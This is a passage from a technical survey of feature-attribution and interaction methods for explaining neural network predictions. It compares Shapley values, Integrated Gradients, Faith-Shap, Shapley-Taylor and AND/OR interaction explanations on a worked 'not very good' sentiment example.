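Gradient × Input takes less computation. It multiplies each input value by the derivative at the input itself. Occlusion masks one feature at a time and records how much the output falls. For the formula with −3ng, both methods give −5.5 for "not", 0.5 for "very" and −0.5 for "good", because f is a straight line in each dial. With −3n²g, Gradient × Input gives −8.5 for "not", while occlusion still gives −5.5. Gradient × Input can also miss a feature whose removal would change the output a lot, if the output has levelled off near the input.

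The occlusion scores add up to −5.5 instead of −1.5, because each word's score includes the full amount of every effect the word takes part in. The scores still correctly show what happens when a single word is deleted. Deleting "good" from "not very good" raises the output from −1.5 to −1, as its occlusion score of −0.5 indicates, whereas its Shapley value of 1 would suggest that the deletion lowers the output.

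If LIME fitted its linear model to all eight rows of the table, with equal weight and no penalty on large coefficients, it would return the Banzhaf values. LIME normally gives more weight to altered inputs that are close to the original, which moves the coefficients towards the occlusion scores.

### Fourteen methods, one system

The examples so far suggest that attribution methods all share out the same effects under different rules. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, proved this for fourteen methods. They expand the network as a Taylor series around the baseline, which turns the output into a sum of products of the differences x_i − b_i. Some terms contain a single feature, and Deng and colleagues call their total for that feature its independent effect, ψ(i). Other terms contain several features. Setting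 a feature to its baseline removes every term that contains it, so the terms containing exactly the features in S add up to the dividend of S, written J(S) in the paper. Each of the fourteen scores then has the form

a_i = Σ_j w_{i,j} ψ(j) + Σ_S w_{i,S} J(S),

and the methods differ in the weights w:

| Method | Effect of a single feature | Effect shared by the set S |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley value | all of it to that feature | 1/\|S\| to each member |
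| Integrated Gradients | all of it to that feature | each term divided in proportion to the exponents |
| Occlusion of one feature | all of it to that feature | the full amount to every member |
| Occlusion of an image patch | all of it to every pixel in the patch | the full amount to every pixel in the patch, member or not |
| Gradient × Input | only a first-order term | nothing |

The paper's example is a scene classifier with the output 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, where each variable is 1 if its object is present. When all three are present, the Shapley value gives the book 3 + 2/3, and occlusion gives it 5.

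The entry for Gradient × Input is easy to misread, because a first-order term depends on where the expansion starts. In the example, the slope for "not" is −1 at the fully masked baseline and −5.5 at the full phrase, where Gradient × Input measures it. The slope at the full phrase includes the interactions, even though the method has no separate term for them.

The list also includes methods such as DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass scores back from the output one layer at a time. For most of these methods, the theorems apply only to a single step between layers. Dividing effects fairly at each step does not guarantee a fair division across the whole network.

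Deng and colleagues then propose three principles. A method should cover nearly all of the Taylor series, give an effect only to the features involved in it, and distribute each effect exactly once. Six methods satisfy all three, including the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients. This result agrees with the axioms, since the third principle is essentially efficiency applied to every effect separately. But the principles don't help anyone choose among the six methods; the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients, for example, divide −3n²g differently.

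### When the scores are no better than guessing

Suppose a model has one feature z, its baseline is 0, and the input is z = 1. A complete method has to give the feature the score f(1) − f(0), whatever the function does in between:

| Function | Score at z = 1 | Output as z rises through 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| z | 1 | rises |
| min(2z, 1) | 1 | stays the same |
| min(3z, 2 − z) | 1 | falls |
| min(2z, 2 − 2z) | 0 | falls |

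A positive score therefore does not show that raising the feature would raise the output, and a score of zero does not show that the output is insensitive to the feature. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this for methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Linear here means only that if a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature must get the score that its own function would give it.

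The theorem concerns someone who sees only the scores and has to decide between two possible behaviours of the model near the input, such as rising and falling. Sensitivity and specificity are the probabilities of deciding correctly in the two cases, each taken for the least favourable model. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

so the two can never add up to more than 1. A coin flip, with 1/2 for each, does equally well.

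Two conditions have to hold. The feature must vary continuously around the input, with part of the baseline distribution lying outside the neighbourhood. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with a piecewise linear continuation outside it. Moderately sized neural networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones on unchanged, are rich enough. Linear models aren't, and most attribution methods give the right answer for them.

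The proof uses the same trick as the table. It starts with a model that depends only on feature j near the input. Changing the function elsewhere can move its average over the baseline, and therefore the score, to any number without changing the model's behaviour near the input.

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to three practical questions: whether the output responds to very small changes in a feature, whether an applicant should raise or lower a feature to get a better result (called recourse), and whether a model depends on something it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. They point to a published clinical-trial analysis in which researchers took Shapley values near zero as evidence that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival results, an inference the theorem does not support.

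The theorem limits what a reader can conclude from the scores of methods such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which satisfy both properties in the theorem. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which is a different claim.

One reply is that the theorem covers the worst case, and real networks may be better behaved. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) supports this in part. It proves that SHAP explanations are uninformative for decision trees in general but become informative if the trees are shallow. It also proves that gradients become informative if the function has small gradients and little curvature. It conjectures that useful local explanations exist for all inputs only when the function is already simple, which is when people need them least.

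Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks, ten for each of five tabular and three image datasets, varying one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction. For both recourse and spurious features, SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost all cases. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. So the problem extends beyond specially constructed functions, although these networks were small and the image tests treated single pixels as features.

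Bilodeau and colleagues blame partly the completeness axiom, which ties the scores to a total that has little to do with nearby inputs, and partly the distant baseline. But for the first three functions in the table, a score of 1 accurately describes the change in output from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The error comes from reading that score as a slope. Moving the baseline close to the input would help, because the score would then measure a nearby change, but the score would no longer explain why the prediction differs from a typical one.

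Anyone who needs to know how the model behaves on nearby inputs can run it on them. To check for a spurious feature, Bilodeau and colleagues draw random values in the neighbourhood and report a dependence if the output changes. If there is a known limit on how fast the output can change, the chance of missing a sizeable effect shrinks exponentially with the number of runs. But the number of runs required grows exponentially with the number of features. For ten features, they estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of dependences of a given size without false alarms. In the "not very good" example, checking the effect of deleting a word takes one extra model call.

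If two features are strongly correlated, retraining a network may change which one it relies on without changing its accuracy. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of the features can then be faithful to each model, stable across models and complete (ordering every pair). This counts against treating one network's ranking as a fact about the data, but not against a Shapley value computed for that fixed network.

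### Irrelevant features with the highest scores

A second line of criticism uses a logical definition of relevance. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the predicted class, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would become insufficient if any feature were removed, and irrelevant otherwise. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) reported functions whose Shapley values conflict with this definition. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) described a small decision tree in which an irrelevant feature has the largest absolute Shapley value.

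Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, then proved that such functions exist for any number of features from about four upwards. We can picture one of their examples, which has four binary inputs, as an alarm. The alarm sounds (output 1) if its main switch is on and exactly one of three sensors has failed. Currently the switch is on and all three sensors work, so the alarm is silent.

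As long as all three sensors work, the alarm stays silent whether the switch is on or off. The three sensors are therefore the only minimal sufficient set, and the switch is irrelevant. To compute Shapley values, Huang and Marques-Silva define v(S) as the average output when the features in S keep their current values and the others are 0 or 1 with equal probability. The switch then contributes:

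| Sensors known to work | v without the switch | v with the switch on | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| one | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| two | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Because every coalition size has equal weight, the switch's score is the average of the last column, 11/64 or about 0.17. Each sensor gets −0.12, so the switch has the largest score even though it is irrelevant.

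Conversely, a relevant feature can have a Shapley value of zero. Another of their functions outputs x₂ when x₃ = 1 and x₁ when x₃ = 0, and the input is (1, 1, 1). The selector x₃ is relevant because fixing x₂ and x₃ together guarantees the output, but fixing only one of them does not. Its Shapley value is zero because learning x₃ lowers the average output by 1/4 if only x₁ is known and raises it by 1/4 if only x₂ is known, and these effects cancel.

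These examples are valid, but the conflict in them comes from the value function, which averages over situations in which sensors fail. In those situations, having the switch on does make an alarm more likely. The examples do not show that the axioms are at fault. The null player axiom requires a zero score only for a feature that never changes v, and the switch changes v in all but one of the coalition sizes. Dropping efficiency doesn't resolve the conflict, because the Banzhaf values are 0.21 for the switch and −0.07 for each sensor.

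*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) reaches the same diagnosis and proposes new value functions while keeping the Shapley value. *The Explanation Game* (2025) bases its version on Shapley and Shubik's 1954 measure of voting power, which depends on whether a voter can change the decision. This version requires only testing whether a set of features is sufficient. In its simplest form, v(S) is 1 if S is sufficient and 0 if it isn't. The alarm then has only one nonzero dividend, 1 for the three sensors together, so each sensor scores 1/3 and the switch scores zero.

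This works for every classifier. Every sufficient set contains a minimal sufficient set, which by definition leaves out irrelevant features. Removing an irrelevant feature from a sufficient set therefore leaves it sufficient, so an irrelevant feature is always a null player and scores zero. A relevant feature completes at least one minimal sufficient set and never makes a sufficient set insufficient, so its score is positive. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) makes this match between zero scores and irrelevance a formal requirement for value functions. It also calls for value functions that work for classes that aren't numbers, which can't be averaged.

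Huang and Marques-Silva show that an irrelevant feature has a non-zero score in at least roughly 2^(2^(n−1)) functions of n binary features. For four features, that is about 250 of the 65,536 possible functions, and the guaranteed share shrinks quickly as n grows. They describe their bounds as loose, so the true share may be much higher. However, a count over all possible functions is weak evidence of how often the conflict arises in the functions that training produces.

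The repaired scores are hard to compute for a large network, because checking sufficiency means ruling out every combination of the other features that would change the class. They also have no sign and ignore the size of the output. Suppose we treat each word of "not very good" as either masked or unmasked and explain only the negative classification. The model gives a negative score to every coalition that contains "not", so "not" is sufficient alone and gets 1, while "very" and "good" get 0. These values correctly and very briefly explain why the phrase counts as negative, but they don't explain why "not very good" scores −1.5 and "not good" scores −2.

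## Scoring groups of features

When each word gets only one score, the score for "very" has to combine the 2 that it adds to "good" with the 0.5 that it adds to "not good". Interaction indices can preserve some of this difference, but for the same network and input, different indices can give the same interaction different sizes and even different signs.

### The discrete derivative

All of these indices use the same basic measurement. For two features i and j, and a coalition T that contains neither,

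Δ_ij v(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T).

This is the discrete derivative. It measures how much the marginal contribution of i changes when j is present. For a group S of any size, the signs alternate as they do in a dividend:

Δ_S v(T) = Σ_{L⊆S} (−1)^(|S|−|L|) v(T ∪ L).

If T is empty, this is the dividend of S. Otherwise it is the sum of the dividends of all sets made up of S and zero or more members of T. Each pair in "not very good" has two discrete derivatives, because the third word can be masked or unmasked:

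| Pair | Third word masked | Third word unmasked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| not, good | −3 | −4.5 |
| very, good | 2 | 0.5 |
| not, very | 0 | −1.5 |

The values in the two columns differ by the three-word dividend, −1.5. A single score for the pair has to combine them. *SHAP-IQ* (2023) proves that any index satisfying the linearity, symmetry and null player axioms is a weighted sum of discrete derivatives, with weights that depend only on the sizes of the sets. Choosing an index therefore means choosing how much weight to give contexts of each size.

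### Why the four axioms no longer give one answer

The Shapley axioms extend naturally to groups. A group that contains a null player scores zero, two groups that differ only in interchangeable features get equal scores, and the scores of all single features and groups add up to v(N) − v(∅). But the uniqueness proof for single features does not carry over to groups.

Take again the game that pays 1 to every coalition containing all of a set T with t members. Suppose the explanation covers single features and pairs. By symmetry, every member of T gets the same score a, and every pair inside T gets the same score b. Efficiency then requires

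t·a + [t(t − 1)/2]·b = 1.

Without pairs, this would give a = 1/t. With pairs, there is one equation for two unknowns. One solution is a = 1/t and b = 0, which gives each feature its Shapley value and each pair a score of zero. This solution satisfies all four axioms but gives no information about interactions.

*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) describes the competing indices as different ways to close this gap. Some authors added a fifth condition, and others gave up efficiency.

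### The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices

Grabisch and Roubens dropped the efficiency requirement and used a recursion instead. The score of a pair is the Shapley value of one feature when the other is always present, minus its Shapley value when the other is always absent. For example, "good" has a Shapley value of −0.75 when "not" is always present and 3 when "not" is always absent, so the pair scores −3.75.

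This is the Shapley interaction index. In terms of dividends, it is

Σ_{T⊇S} I(T) / (|T| − |S| + 1).

One can also compute the index by merging the members of S into one player, adding the players in random order, and averaging the discrete derivative of S over the coalitions that come before the merged player. With three words, this is the average of the two columns above, which gives −3.75 for "not" and "good", 1.25 for "very" and "good", and −0.75 for "not" and "very". The index measures how strongly the members of a group change each other's effects, averaged over contexts.

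The scores don't divide up the prediction. The single words' scores are their Shapley values, which already add up to −1.5, and the pairs' scores add another −3.25.

The Banzhaf interaction index applies the same recursion to Banzhaf values. It gives equal weight to every coalition of the other features, so each dividend is multiplied by (1/2)^(|T|−|S|). For three words, the pair scores are the same as before, because each pair has only two contexts. The index also fails efficiency, but it satisfies 2-efficiency, which means that merging two features gives a feature whose score is the sum of theirs. If "very good" becomes one feature, it scores 1.75, the sum of the two words' Banzhaf values, 0.625 and 1.125. Their Shapley values add up to only 1.5. The Banzhaf index is therefore convenient when the division of the input into features is somewhat arbitrary.

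### n-Shapley values

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, restored efficiency by correcting the scores of the smaller groups. The n in "n-Shapley values" is the highest order in the explanation, written k below because n is already the number of features. Groups of size k keep their Shapley interaction index. For a smaller group of size s, the score is

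I(S) + Σ_{T⊃S, |T|>k} c(T) I(T), with c(T) = Σ_{j=0}^{k−s} C(m, j) B_j / (m − j + 1),

where m = |T| − s, and B_j are the Bernoulli numbers 1, −1/2, 1/6, 0 and so on. For k = 2, each single feature simply gets its Shapley value minus half the sum of its pair scores. "Not" gets −3 − ½(−3.75 − 0.75) = −0.75, "very" gets 0.25, and "good" gets 2.25. Together with the pairs, these add up to −1.5.

Comparing the explanations as k increases shows how much of a feature's score came from groups. But the scores at intermediate orders can be misleading when read individually. For example, "very" gets 0.25, although the network returns 0 for "very" alone. The 0.25 compensates for the three-word dividend being counted too heavily in the pairs.

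### The Shapley-Taylor index

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, kept efficiency and added an axiom called interaction distribution. If an effect requires all members of T, then no smaller group inside T gets any of it, unless that group has the maximum size k. In the equation above, this sets a = 0, and efficiency then determines b. The index is

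- I(S), if S has fewer than k members;
- Σ_{T⊇S} I(T) / C(|T|, k), if S has exactly k members.

For k = 2, the single words keep their dividends of −1, 0 and 2. Each pair gets its own dividend plus a third of the three-word dividend, which gives −3.5 for "not" and "good", 1.5 for "very" and "good", and −0.5 for "not" and "very". The index thus gives each word its effect alone and divides the rest of the score among the pairs.

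Group scores can also be defined with random orders. In each order, the dividend of a set T goes to the last k members of T to join, rather than only to the last one as under the Shapley value. In the order "not", "very", "good", the −1.5 goes to the pair "very" and "good". *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) points out that the scores add up correctly within each order, so efficiency holds for any weighting of the orders, as it does for single features.

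Tsai and colleagues object that scores below order k depend only on the fully masked context. A feature that has no effect on its own gets a score of zero, however much it contributes to larger coalitions.

### Faith-Shap

Tsai and colleagues start from what the scores should predict. Someone who knows the scores of single features and pairs can estimate the output on any masked input by adding up the scores of all groups inside it. *Faith-Shap* chooses the scores that minimise the error of these estimates:

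Σ_S μ(S) [v(S) − Σ_{T⊆S, |T|≤k} E_T]², with μ(S) = (n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|)].

The weight μ is infinite for the fully masked and the fully unmasked input, so the estimates must be exact there, and this gives efficiency. For k = 1, the solution is the Shapley value. Tsai and colleagues prove that, among all indices defined by a weighted fit of this kind, only this one satisfies all four axioms. With s = |S| and t = |T|, it equals

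E_S = I(S) + (−1)^(k−s) · [s/(k + s)] · C(k, s) · Σ_{T⊃S, |T|>k} [C(t − 1, k) / C(t + k − 1, k + s)] · I(T).

For three words, the six partly masked inputs have equal weight. No combination of single and pair scores can represent the three-word dividend of −1.5, and the best fit spreads it evenly as an error of 0.25 on each of the six. The resulting scores are the same as the second-order n-Shapley values. Shapley-Taylor instead reproduces the single words exactly and makes larger errors on the pairs:

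| Words left unmasked | Network | n-Shapley and Faith-Shap | Shapley-Taylor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| not | −1 | −0.75 | −1 |
| very | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| good | 2 | 2.25 | 2 |
| not, very | −1 | −1.25 | −1.5 |
| not, good | −2 | −2.25 | −2.5 |
| very, good | 4 | 3.75 | 3.5 |
| not, very, good | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

Both are far more accurate than the sum of the Shapley values, which predicted 1.5 for "very good".

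Faith-Shap gives the optimal fit only for its own weights, although *TT-FSI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) calls it the principled choice when fidelity matters because it alone fits optimally. If all eight inputs count equally, Faith-Banzhaf, another index from the same paper, fits best. It reduces every error to 0.1875, but the full phrase now has this error too, with a prediction of −1.3125.

### Where the indices disagree

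The example can't distinguish n-Shapley values from Faith-Shap, because a pair has only one other word as context. The two methods differ on a pure four-way effect, such as an output that is 1 when four particular features are all present and 0 otherwise.

To see why the scores differ, keep each of the other features with probability x and take the expected discrete derivative of a pair. Here it is x², because the pair matters only if both of the other features are present. Each index averages this quantity over x with a different weight, as formulas in *Faith-Shap* show:

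| Index, up to pairs | Weight on x | Score of each pair | Score of each single feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley interaction | the same for all x | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| n-Shapley | the same for all x | 1/3 | −1/4 |
| Faith-Shap | 6x(1 − x), highest at half | 3/10 | −1/5 |
| Banzhaf interaction | only x = 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 2(1 − x), highest at zero | 1/6 | 0 |

The weights apply to the pairs. With six pairs and four single features, the scores add up to 1 for n-Shapley, Faith-Shap and Shapley-Taylor, but to 3 for the Shapley interaction index and 2 for the Banzhaf index. The Shapley interaction index inflates group effects more as the groups get larger. For an effect that requires n features, its pair scores alone add up to n/2.

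All of the indices satisfy linearity, symmetry and the null player axiom. They differ in the other conditions when k is at least 2 but smaller than the number of features:

| Index | Efficiency | Recursion | Interaction distribution | Best weighted fit | 2-efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley interaction | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Banzhaf interaction | no | yes | no | no | yes |
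| n-Shapley | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Shapley-Taylor | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Faith-Shap | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Faith-Banzhaf | no | no | no | yes | yes |

Researchers tend to defend their own index with an example that suits it. Tsai and colleagues, who proposed Faith-Shap, imagine eleven people working on a task. A person alone produces nothing. In larger teams, each person contributes 1, and each pair loses 0.1 to friction. Faith-Shap gives each pair −0.091, close to the friction. The Shapley interaction index gives zero, and Shapley-Taylor gives +0.1. The positive score comes from the smallest context, an empty team, where two people together produce 1.9 but either alone would produce nothing. Shapley-Taylor gives small contexts the most weight, so this gain outweighs the friction.

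Dhamdhere and colleagues use the example of a majority vote among three features, where the output is 1 if at least two are present. Shapley-Taylor gives each pair 1/3 and each single feature zero, which fits the intuition that a majority depends on cooperation. The Shapley interaction index gives every pair zero, which they consider a defect. But Faith-Shap also gives every pair zero, and gives each single feature 1/3. A pair's discrete derivative is 1 when the third feature is absent and −1 when it is present, and these values cancel. A pair score of zero therefore doesn't show that the features act independently.

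### Integrated Hessians

For differentiable networks, derivatives can take the place of most of the masking. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, observed that the Integrated Gradients score of a feature is itself a differentiable function of the input. They therefore apply Integrated Gradients to that score, to find how much feature j contributed to the score of feature i. For two different features, the result is

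Γ_ij = (x_i − b_i)(x_j − b_j) ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j (b + αβ(x − b)) dα dβ.

The method is called Integrated Hessians, after the matrix of second derivatives. For each feature i, the scores Γ_ij, summed over all j including i itself, add up to the Integrated Gradients score of i. All the scores together add up to f(x) − f(b).

Networks with ReLU units consist of linear pieces, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU with a smooth approximation, without retraining the network. Their method was slower than the alternatives when there were few features but faster when there were many. For 1,000 inputs with 500 features each, they estimated that even a rough sampling of the Shapley interaction index would take 1,000 hours.

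In a comparison of two sentiment models, the transformer DistilBERT classified the sentence "this movie was not bad" as positive with 98.2% confidence, while a convolutional network trained from scratch classified it as negative with 97.6% confidence. DistilBERT had a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". The convolutional network had mostly negative interactions, such as one between "movie" and "bad", so it had apparently not learned the negation.

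The sizes of these interactions are easy to misread. In the formula for "not very good" from the last section, "not" and "good" get −0.92 in each direction, or −1.83 in total, although their dividend is −3. The first pass splits the −3 into −1.5 for each word. The second pass splits each −1.5 between them again, so half of the interaction ends up in the terms for the single words. "Not" gets −1.92 as its own effect, although alone it lowers the score by only 1.

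### Attributing attributions

*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) avoids this leakage by keeping feature i unmasked throughout. The other features are the players in a game called the metagame. The value of a coalition S is the attribution of i when only i and the features in S are unmasked. The Shapley value of feature j in this game is the meta-attribution of j to i.

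With the Shapley value as the original attribution, "not" has the following metagame:

| Other words unmasked | Shapley value of "not" |
| --- | --- |
| none | −1 |
| very | −1 |
| good | −2.5 |
| very, good | −3 |

"Good" changes the score of "not" by −1.5 if it joins first and by −2 if it joins last, so its meta-attribution is the average, −1.75. The meta-attribution of "very" is −0.25. These two values and the score of "not" alone, −1, add up to the Shapley value of "not", −3. The meta-attribution of "not" to "good" is also −1.75, and the meta-attributions in the two directions add up to the pair's Shapley-Taylor score, −3.5. Baniecki and colleagues prove that this holds in general.

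With other attribution methods, the two directions can differ. For example, if the negation term is −3n²g instead of −3ng and the original method is Integrated Gradients, "good" changes the score of "not" by −2.25, while "not" changes the score of "good" by −1.25. The difference comes from how Integrated Gradients divides that term, so it isn't evidence that one word acts on the other inside the network.

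The construction works with any attribution method that can run on masked inputs. Baniecki and colleagues tested it on CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. They combined four labelled images into a grid and measured what share of the interactions linked each object's name to the right part of the grid. With four objects named, the gradient-based method Grad-ECLIP scored 0.25, the same as chance, and its meta-attributions scored 0.84. Grad-ECLIP is a fairly weak baseline here because it doesn't produce a separate map for each word. Two methods designed for pairs, FIxLIP and exCLIP, scored 0.79 and 0.86. The best meta-attributions, based on attention, scored 0.90. For language models, Baniecki and colleagues present only a small set of prompts, which they call a qualitative showcase.

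Meta-attributions also have the faults of the method they explain. For f = x₁ + x₁x₂² with a baseline of zero, the meta-attributions of Gradient × Input add up to x₁ + 3x₁x₂², because Gradient × Input isn't complete.

### Interactions in language and speech models

Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, used interactions to test whether language models treat grammatically related words as units. They studied two older models: GPT-2, which predicts the next token from the preceding ones, and BERT, which fills in a missing token from the text on both sides. They call their measure the Shapley-Taylor index, but it is a single discrete derivative with all other tokens present, not an average over contexts. Because the model's output is a vector, the derivative is too, and they divide its length by the length of the original output. For "not" and "good" in the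 running example, this would give 4.5/1.5 = 3. The measure has no sign, so it can't distinguish words that reinforce each other from words that cancel.

The sentences came from Wikipedia articles and were at most 50 tokens long. In both models, tokens interacted more strongly when they were close to each other and to the predicted token. Singhvi and colleagues therefore grouped pairs that matched on both distances, and within each group they correlated interaction with syntactic distance, the number of grammatical links between two words. Every statistically significant correlation was negative, so words separated by fewer links interacted more strongly. The correlations were stronger in BERT than in GPT-2. Because the paper reports only significant correlations, it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its typical size.

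Words in fixed expressions such as "break a leg" also tended to interact more than average, at all distances in BERT and mainly at longer ones in GPT-2. But fragments of the same word interacted less than average in BERT, probably because the context makes each fragment easy to predict. So even tokens that clearly belong together can interact weakly.

The same group applied the measure to wav2vec 2.0, a speech model trained on 960 hours of English. They used 92 hours of test recordings from 1,570 voices and masked short stretches of sound by replacing them with silence. Neighbouring stretches interacted more around a boundary between a consonant and a vowel than between two consonants. This agrees with phonetics, since the sound of a vowel depends heavily on the consonants around it.

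### Choosing an index and an order

The choice of index matters only if some effects involve more features than the chosen order. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that if all dividends of more than k features are zero, then n-Shapley values, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap of order k all equal the dividends. With marginal masking, this condition holds for every model that is a sum of functions of at most k features each. Computing two of these indices is therefore a quick check, because a noticeable difference between them means that groups of more than k features matter.

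If they do differ, the choice depends on the question:

| Question | Index |
| --- | --- |
| How well can pairs predict the output on other masked inputs? | Faith-Shap, or Faith-Banzhaf if all inputs count equally |
| What does each feature do alone, and what is left for groups? | Shapley-Taylor |
| How strongly do two features change each other's effects on average? | Shapley or Banzhaf interaction |
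| How does the explanation change as it gets more detailed? | n-Shapley |

Software rarely limits the choice of index. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that supports up to ten indices. The program can calculate different indices from the same model calls, so comparing them takes little extra computation.

An explanation for 16 features has 136 scores if it stops at pairs and 696 if it stops at triples. One can start with pairs, use the scores to predict the outputs already measured on masked inputs, and add triples if the errors are too large.

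Estimating higher-order effects also requires more precise outputs. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this with checkerboard functions, whose only effect involves all the relevant features together. Marginal masking estimates each output from a sample of the data. With enough samples, they recovered a three-way effect precisely. They could detect a seven-way effect but not measure it precisely with a reasonable number of samples. Small samples also produced spurious lower-order effects, which a reader could easily mistake for real pairwise effects.

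A model can be easy to understand even if describing it requires high-order interactions. In the same paper, a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an input by looking at the most similar training examples, had very strong high-order interactions. Those few examples explain its decision better than any list of interactions.

### Redundancy and opposition

A negative pair score means that two features together add less to the output than the sum of their separate effects. People often read this as a conflict, but the features may also be redundant. Suppose "great" and "superb" each score 2, and "great, superb" also scores 2. The pair's dividend is 2 − 2 − 2 = −2, because either word is enough. Now suppose "good" scores 2, "hardly" scores 0, and "hardly good" scores 0. The dividend is again −2, but because "hardly" cancels "good". The separate outputs distinguish the two cases, since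 adding "hardly" to "good" lowers the score, whereas adding "great" or "superb" to the other does not.

In *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games*, Chang, Lee and Choi (2025) argue that negative interactions in neural networks usually come from redundancy and saturation. An example is 10σ(7x₁ + 6x₂) + 10σ(2x₃ + 0.1x₄), where σ is the S-shaped curve that turns log odds into probabilities. Either x₁ or x₂ alone pushes the first term almost to its maximum of 10, so their dividend is −4.96. Because the two features share the credit, x₁ has a Shapley value of only 2.51, compared with 3.73 for x₃, although x₁ has a much larger coefficient.

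When the separate effects are negative, redundancy makes the pair score positive. Tsai and colleagues explained a BERT model that predicts the probability that a film review is positive. In a review beginning "Truly appalling waste of space", the pair "appalling" and "waste" scored +0.357. This is probably because either word alone lowers the probability so far that the second has little left to lower, not because the phrase raises the predicted probability. Dhamdhere and colleagues found the same pattern in a model of house prices. When the prediction was below average, single features tended to have negative scores and pairs positive ones.

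Redundancy may also come from the data rather than the model. In the earlier example of two features that always agree, the model uses only one of them, but conditional masking gives the pair a dividend of 1 − 1 − 1 + 1/2 = −1/2. Marginal masking gives it a dividend of zero.

Chang and colleagues propose a score that adds only a feature's positive interactions to its effect alone, so that redundancy doesn't hide important features. In the saturated function, this gives x₁ 4.99 and x₃ 3.81, the order their coefficients suggest. But the rule also removes negative interactions that come from features with opposing effects. For "not very good", it gives "not" −1, "very" 0.75 and "good" 2.75. These add up to 2.5, although the network scores the phrase at −1.5, because the rule removes the negative interactions produced by the negation. Chang and colleagues warn against removing negative interactions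 where a fall in the output is meaningful, as in a sentiment score.

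## Rewriting a prediction as a list of AND and OR terms

An interaction index compresses the dividends into a shorter list of scores. Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University skips this step and reports the large dividends as the explanation. The group calls a dividend an AND effect because it is added to the network's output only when every feature in the set is unmasked. In 2023 the group added OR effects, which can make the list much shorter, but many different lists then fit the same table of outputs.

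### The logical model

Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, write the explanation as a small model in its own right:

h(x′) = Σ_S I_and(S) · AND(S, x′) + Σ_S I_or(S) · OR(S, x′).

Here x′ is the input with some features masked. AND(S, x′) is 1 if all features in S are unmasked and 0 otherwise. OR(S, x′) is 1 if at least one feature in S is unmasked and 0 otherwise. The effects I_and(S) and I_or(S) stay the same however the input is masked. To predict the network's output on x′, we add up the effects of all terms that equal 1, plus the network's output on the fully masked input.

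For "not very good", AND terms alone are enough, since the five non-zero dividends already reproduce all eight outputs in the table.

The group calls this property universal matching: the full list reproduces the network's output on all 2^n masked inputs. For AND terms it is the inversion formula again. OR terms have a formula of their own,

I_or(S) = −Σ_{L⊆S} (−1)^(|S|−|L|) v(N∖L),

which masks the features in L instead of keeping them. Either kind can explain the phrase without the other:

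| Set | Using only AND terms | Using only OR terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| not | −1 | −5.5 |
| very | 0 | 0.5 |
| good | 2 | −0.5 |
| not, very | 0 | 1.5 |
| not, good | −3 | 4.5 |
| very, good | 2 | −0.5 |
| not, very, good | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Sum of absolute values | 9.5 | 14.5 |

The OR effect of a single word is its occlusion score. The OR effect of a pair is the negative of its discrete derivative with the third word unmasked. So the AND list describes what happens as we add words to a fully masked input, and the OR list describes what happens as we remove words from the full phrase.

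In *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, Li and Zhang (2023) split every output into two parts, v(S) = v_and(S) + v_or(S), and explain v_and with AND terms and v_or with OR terms. In *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024) prove that universal matching holds for every split. The AND terms reproduce v_and by the inversion formula. An OR term is off only when all its features are masked, so the OR effects are the dividends of v_or with "masked" and "unmasked" swapped and the sign reversed. The same formula therefore reproduces v_or, and the two parts add up to v.

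Like the inversion formula, universal matching guarantees only that the sums come out right. It gives no reason to prefer one split over another.

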